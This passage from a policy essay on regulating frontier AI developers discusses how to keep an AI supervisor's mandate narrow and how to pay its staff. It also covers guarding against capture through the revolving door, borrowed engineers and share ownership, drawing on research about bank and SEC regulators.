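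Giving the supervisor its own statutory goal would help only a little if the secretary could dismiss its head. Congress could still bar the department's trade officials from taking part in decisions about individual models, except through written comments that the supervisor must publish, so the department could argue for a sale only in public. Congress could also give the supervisor separate staff and forbid it to run export programs or advise companies on their products.

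### How a safety mandate can spread

A supervisor with safety as its only goal could still be given many jobs. Wills warns that supervision may expand over time, which would add to the burden on companies and draw attention away from the most serious risks. Chatbots may harm children, invent facts about real people, reproduce copyrighted books or discriminate against job applicants. After a scandal over any of these, the AI supervisor would seem the natural agency to deal with it, giving legislators a reason to expand its mandate.

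These are serious harms, and many have victims who can complain. The supervisor could report how many complaints it had resolved, just as it could report how many products it had approved. Examiners would gradually move toward this work and away from testing for dangers that had not yet occurred. The FSA's experience with customer protection suggests this could happen even if everyone at the agency cared about safety.

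Wills would limit the mandate to the most serious risks and leave other problems to regulators better placed to handle them. For example, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue deceptive chatbots, and employment regulators could handle discrimination. Congress could list the dangers that allow the AI supervisor to block a model, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. Adding a danger to the list permanently would require a new law.

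The supervisor should still be able to look at evidence of smaller harms. Kirakul and colleagues point out that a bank's mistreatment of customers may reveal weak management that also threatens the bank's safety. Similarly, a developer that repeatedly ignored reports of harm to children might also ignore a warning from its own biological weapons team. The examiner could review how the company had handled the reports and use her findings to decide how closely to inspect its other work. She would pass the complaints to the agency responsible for handling them.

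A fixed list of dangers could leave out one that nobody had foreseen. The law could let the supervisor add a danger to the list for a year, after which its power over that danger would lapse unless Congress confirmed it. If Congress did so, it should also fund the extra examiners, who would otherwise have to come from the teams already testing for catastrophic risks.

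## Can a supervisor pay for expertise without being captured through its staff?

Few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and most of them could earn several times a government salary at the companies an AI supervisor would examine. A supervisor that pays too little may fail to hire them, or may lose them once they have learned the job. Those who stay may go easy on a developer because they hope to work there next.

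### What agencies may pay

Most American civil servants are on a common pay scale, which stopped at about $197,000 in 2026. After the thrift failures of the 1980s, Congress let the banking agencies that live on charges to banks, including the OCC and the FDIC, set their own pay. An experienced examiner at either can earn more than $200,000. (The median American financial examiner, counting those at private firms, earned about $90,000 in 2024.)

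Most agencies that depend on appropriations have no such freedom over pay. The SEC and the CFTC are exceptions, because Congress gave them similar pay rules in 2002. But the CFTC has to fit its salaries into the budget Congress approves, so paying each lawyer more means employing fewer of them.

The existing AI offices pay far less than industry. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office was advertising jobs with lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies could easily get packages worth over $1 million. The office still had no head for its safety unit. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered technical staff up to about £145,000.

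The table applies Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer to a supervisor with 150 staff and the $200 million budget from the earlier levy example. It assumes that an experienced examiner costs $200,000.

| Staff | Yearly pay | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 150 examiners at $200,000 | $30 million | 15% |
| 100 examiners at $200,000 and 50 engineers at $1 million | $70 million | 35% |
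| 150 engineers at $1 million | $150 million | 75% |

Paying everyone the industry rate would cost an extra $120 million a year. That is a third of the CFTC's whole budget, but only 0.06% of the $200 billion in AI revenue used in the levy example, so developers could easily afford it. The obstacle is political, because Congress would have to let civil servants earn two and a half times the president's salary.

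The mixed staff in the middle row looks the most sensible. Someone has to check whether a test of a model was sound, and that may take an engineer paid $1 million. Reading committee minutes and noticing evasive answers takes an examiner's skills, and banks have never had to pay that much for those.

Wills thinks agencies can compete for talented people by offering them a chance to serve the public and make real decisions. This evidently attracts some of them, since the EU office has hired from Google. Keeping them is harder. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) reports that 88% of the people who started in American bank regulation in 1988 stayed at least three years, but only 64% of those who started two decades later did, and that the most educated left soonest.

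Performance pay may not help a supervisor keep its productive staff. Research by Jason Chen, Jakub Hajda and Joseph Kalmenovitz, summarized on ProMarket's *Joseph Kalmenovitz* page, found that it made regulators work harder but also led the productive ones to quit for industry.

### Does the hope of an industry job make officials lenient?

Economists have two theories about how officials act when they expect to take jobs in the industry they regulate, a pattern known as the revolving door. Under the quid pro quo theory, an examiner overlooks a bank's problems so that the bank will hire her. Under the schooling theory, she is strict, to show employers that she knows the rules and can find violations. Under the schooling theory, officials may also favor needlessly complicated rules, because these make their knowledge worth more.

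The revolving door can also spread good practice. Legal History Blog (2023) describes research on the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when American supervisors hired able examiners at low pay on the promise of later careers in banking. Agency heads complained about losing them but also thought the banks gained, because the country had thousands of small banks and few trained bankers. A former AI examiner might similarly improve a developer's safety testing.

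Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 online résumés of people who had worked for American bank regulators. More of these people left for industry at times and in states with more severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop unsafe practices. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left when their agency was strict. The result fits the schooling theory, as does the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that lenient states did not lose more examiners to finance. But banks under pressure may simply need more people who understand regulators, and Lucca and colleagues did not track whether the strict examiners were the ones who got the jobs. They call this part of their evidence somewhat naive.

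Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied American financial firms from 2001 to 2015. In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator as an executive or director, the firm-specific part of its share price volatility fell by about 7.5% of the average. Firms also borrowed less. Neither happened when they hired executives without regulatory experience, or former regulators from an agency that did not regulate them. Shive and Forster conclude that firms hire former regulators when they need to reduce risk, perhaps because their regulator has told them to.

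They also found little sign of lower fines or fewer enforcement actions in the two years before and after a hire. But they could count only public actions, and an examiner who wanted to favor a bank would more likely do so in a confidential rating.

### Officials who turn down raises

The strongest evidence for leniency comes from an American law that bars senior officials from contacting their former agency on anyone's behalf for a year after they leave. Whether an official counts as senior depends on basic salary, and the threshold was $172,400 in 2021, so officials who plan to become lobbyists have a reason to keep their salary just below the threshold.

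*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021. In 33 agencies, including the OCC, the FDIC, the SEC and the CFTC, unusually many people earned just under the threshold. They had been promoted more often than their colleagues earlier in their careers, but accepted fewer promotions as they neared the threshold. They were also more likely to leave government and become lobbyists. The pattern was more common in agencies with more independence from elected officials, though the study can't establish whether independence causes it.

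About half the staff in these agencies appeared to respond to the threshold, giving up 7.4% of their pay. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimates changed as the research developed. A July 2023 draft by Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that 31% of staff gave up 15% of their pay, while an undated version of *Closing the Revolving Door* estimates that 32% gave up 5%.

The SEC provided a natural experiment because its staff were exempt from the restriction until April 2014. They started to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. Enforcement lawyers who earned just above the threshold, and whose outside job prospects were therefore worse, then brought more cases than those just below it. They were also more willing to pursue contested cases and allegations of fraud. This suggests that the hope of an outside job had made some of them lenient. However, by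 then 94% of the lawyers near the threshold were below it, up from 64%, and the few who remained above may have cared more about prosecuting fraud than about working in industry.

The study's model gives a rough idea of how much stronger the temptation would be in AI. In its simplest form, the largest raise an official would refuse in order to avoid the restriction is

raise refused, as a share of pay = λ × θ × τ / (r − μ)

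Here λ is the yearly chance of an industry offer, and θ is industry pay as a multiple of government pay, reduced to account for what the official would miss about public service. The restriction costs her a share τ of her future industry earnings, r is her discount rate, and μ is the growth rate of her pay. Suppose λ is 10%, τ is 3% (one year out of a remaining career of about 33), and r − μ is 6%. If θ is 1.5, she will refuse a raise of up to 7.5% that comes with the restriction. If θ is 5, as it might be for an engineer on a government salary of $200,000, she will refuse a raise of up to 25%, or $50,000 a year. At equal pay (θ = 1) the figure is 5%, so raising salaries would weaken the temptation far more than most restrictions could.

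### Former officials and advisers on bank boards

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2016), in *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, studied 448 listed American bank groups from 2001 to 2013 to test whether a bank's personal connections to regulators weaken its supervision. Of these groups, 157 had a director with ties to a regulator. When a bank takes more risk, its supervisor should make it hold more capital. Connected banks increased their capital by less than other banks did for the same rise in risk, which left taxpayers with more of the potential losses.

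Only 14% of these connections came from directors who had worked for a regulator. The rest came from advisory posts, such as a seat on the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank, whose holders have no say in supervision. The effect appeared when the Fed supervised a bank with ties to the Fed, but not when the OCC or the FDIC supervised one. If the directors were contributing technical knowledge of the rules, the effect should have appeared under all three agencies. The effect was also no larger in more corrupt states, although state corruption is a crude way to detect a secret bargain. Lim and colleagues suspect that supervisors had a higher opinion of banks whose directors they knew.

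This conflicts with Shive and Forster's finding that firms became safer after hiring former regulators. But the two studies mostly cover different people, and a firm could reduce its risk after a hire while still holding less capital than a strict supervisor would demand. The SEC evidence is harder to reconcile with the résumé evidence. Schooling may dominate among bank examiners and leniency among enforcement lawyers, but nobody has tested both groups in the same way.

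The schooling theory probably applies less well to AI. A bank examiner who offends one bank can look for work at thousands of others, or at the law and consulting firms that advise them. An AI examiner might have only five serious prospective employers, and if her work is confidential, only the developer she examines will see how good she is.

### Capture without a job offer

Higher pay would not prevent cultural capture. James Kwak, the law professor who developed the idea in a 2013 essay, described three ways it happens. Regulators favor people they see as members of their own group, defer to people with higher status, and dislike disappointing people they know.

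All of these are easy to imagine in AI. An examiner and a developer's head of safety may have studied in the same laboratory and still meet at the same conferences. If the head of safety tells the examiner that a worrying test result was a fluke, she may believe him because he has always been careful and honest, even though he may be sincerely mistaken.

Dutch supervisors who had come from finance identified more with the industry and performed worse on some supervisory tasks as a result, according to a survey by Veltrop and De Haan cited by Lim and colleagues. About a third of executive directors at Europe's national bank supervisors had also worked in finance, Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues report in *The reverse revolving door in the supervision of European banks*. Bank shares rose when former bankers were appointed and fell when outsiders were. Colonnello and colleagues think investors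 valued the former bankers' closeness to the banks more than their expertise.

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a review of the risk of capture in the OCC's supervision of large banks. The OCC already had safeguards, including a five-year limit on how long an examiner could lead the team at one bank. The GAO found weaknesses in how the agency recorded its decisions and managed conflicts of interest. Poor records matter because capture seldom leaves other evidence. If an examiner drops a criticism after meeting the bank's managers without recording why, a later reviewer cannot tell whether she learned something new or gave in to pressure.

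### Do the usual remedies work with five employers?

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills lists measures that financial and nuclear regulators use against capture. They include rotating examiners at least every five years, moving work away from the company's offices, making officials wait several years before joining a firm they supervised, examining one issue across many firms, and having outsiders review the supervisor.

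Most of the evidence for rotating supervisory staff comes from agencies that neglected to do it. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* describes a 2024 GAO study of the FDIC's case managers, who make important decisions about banks but did not always have to rotate. Examiners reported biased behavior, including possibly inappropriate informal meetings. An AI supervisor should therefore rotate both its examiners and the managers who can overrule them.

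If an agency supervised five developers, rotating examiners among them would still break up friendships between examiners and company staff. It would do little about an examiner's hope of being hired by a developer, since the next one on her schedule is also a possible employer. She would also arrive at a rival knowing the first developer's secrets.

Examiners who work off-site are less likely to befriend the staff they supervise, but they are also less informed. *Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), which used the Fed's confidential ratings of 2,593 bank groups, describes a model that predicted 70–80% of ratings from public data alone. The ratings of examiners who worked farther from a bank were closer to the model's predictions, which suggests that they had learned less in private. An AI supervisor would lose more than it gained by giving up on-site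 access, because it has even less public data and developers may refuse to let their most sensitive models leave the building.

**Cooling-off periods.** Since 2004, American law has required senior bank examiners to wait one year after leaving their agency before working for a bank whose examination they led. In the model used by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, extending the federal restriction on senior officials from one year to two would have modest effects, reducing leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Results are mixed in the studies they review of other officials. A one-year ban made congressional staff less likely to become lobbyists, while longer bans on state legislators made no clear difference. Bans on utility commissioners led to shorter terms in office.

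A ban on joining any company she has examined would be much harder on an AI examiner than on a bank examiner. If she has compared all five developers, she can't work anywhere in the frontier industry until the ban ends, and by then her skills may be out of date. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports a warning from Lucca and colleagues that limits on movement could make it harder to attract and keep the best people.

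The supervisor could pay former employees while they wait out the ban. If 20 of its 150 staff left each year and each waited two years on $500,000 a year, it would be paying 40 former employees a total of $20 million a year, a tenth of its budget. That is expensive, but it is probably the only way to have a long ban and still recruit good engineers. The ban should cover everyone with influence over a developer, whatever their salary, so that nobody can avoid it by refusing a raise.

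A supervisor can examine one issue across all developers at once, which works better with five companies than with 5,000. If four of them test a model for two weeks before using it internally and the fifth takes two days, an examiner friendly to the fifth will find it hard to call two days normal. The comparison won't reveal a bad practice that all five share. There seems to be no good study of whether such comparisons reduce capture in banking, but state and federal examiners have rated the same banks differently, which shows how a comparison can expose leniency.

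**Peer review.** In 2013 a team that included supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore reviewed the OCC at its own request. In response, the OCC made rotation more formal and expanded its comparisons between banks, although the GAO still found gaps six years later. Britain's AI Security Institute could review an American AI supervisor in the same way, subject to security clearances. Its staff may hope to work for the same five companies, but they would be judging the supervisor's files and have less reason to protect a particular developer. They would also be more independent than the big accounting firms were when they reviewed each other.

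Comparisons and outside reviews are the safeguards least weakened by the small number of employers, because they reveal leniency without requiring examiners to give up their careers. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that stronger internal governance may do more than longer bans.

### Borrowed engineers

Thomas would have developers lend engineers, or second them, to help draft the rules. In *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, his earlier version of the plan, they would help write the rules for audits. Secondments are cheap and bring in current knowledge that a permanent employee gradually loses. But a seconded engineer has a stronger reason to favor industry than a permanent employee who hopes to work there, because she already has an industry job and will return to it.

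In 2021 the *New York Times* found at least 35 cases in which someone left a big accounting firm for a US government tax job and later returned to the same firm, at least 16 of them as partners. Some had helped write rules that favored their firms' clients. These were ordinary hires, and a formal secondment would tie staff more closely to their employer.

Research on the SEC suggests that such loyalties last. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) studied SEC staff who reviewed the filings of companies with ties to the accounting firms where those staff had worked. According to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, the SEC can have more staff available, but at the risk of worse reviews. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* says that old professional identities weaken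 after several years in government, and that the usual waits of one or two years may be too short.

A secondment would normally end before that happened. Borrowed engineers could still explain how models work and propose tests, as long as permanent staff decided which tests to adopt. The borrowed engineers should not examine any developer or see the files of their employers' rivals. Publishing the name and employer of everyone who worked on a rule would also let outsiders check whether the rule favors those employers.

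### Shares in AI companies

Shares can create a conflict of interest even for someone who never wants to work in industry again. Suppose an engineer joins the supervisor with $5 million of stock in her former employer. If the supervisor delayed that company's new model and the share price fell 2% as a result, she would lose $100,000, or half a year's pay on a $200,000 salary.

US law generally forbids federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and the OCC also bars its staff from owning most bank shares. An AI supervisor would need a similar ban on owning shares in AI developers, their large investors, chip makers and cloud companies. The ban could exempt broad index funds, since almost everyone with a pension owns some technology stock.

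Selling shares in a private developer may be difficult, because employees often need the company's permission or have to wait for it to arrange a sale. A developer could therefore keep a financial hold on a former employee who is now examining it. Congress could require developers to let departing staff sell at a recent independent valuation when they join the supervisor. Officials who have to sell to avoid a conflict of interest can already postpone the tax on their gains, which removes one reason to refuse the job. Until an engineer had sold her shares, she would have to stay out of decisions about her old employer and probably about other developers too, since a delay for one developer benefits its rivals.

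The rules should also bind the people above the examiners. The Revolving Door Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of the industry, objects that David Sacks helped steer President Trump's AI policy despite extensive AI investments. Sacks had sold many of his holdings and worked under official ethics waivers that let him keep others. The group also tracks AI companies that have hired senior officials from the Biden administration, so the problem exists in both parties. A statute could forbid waivers for anyone who takes part in a decision about a particular model, or at least require the supervisor to publish each waiver before the decision.
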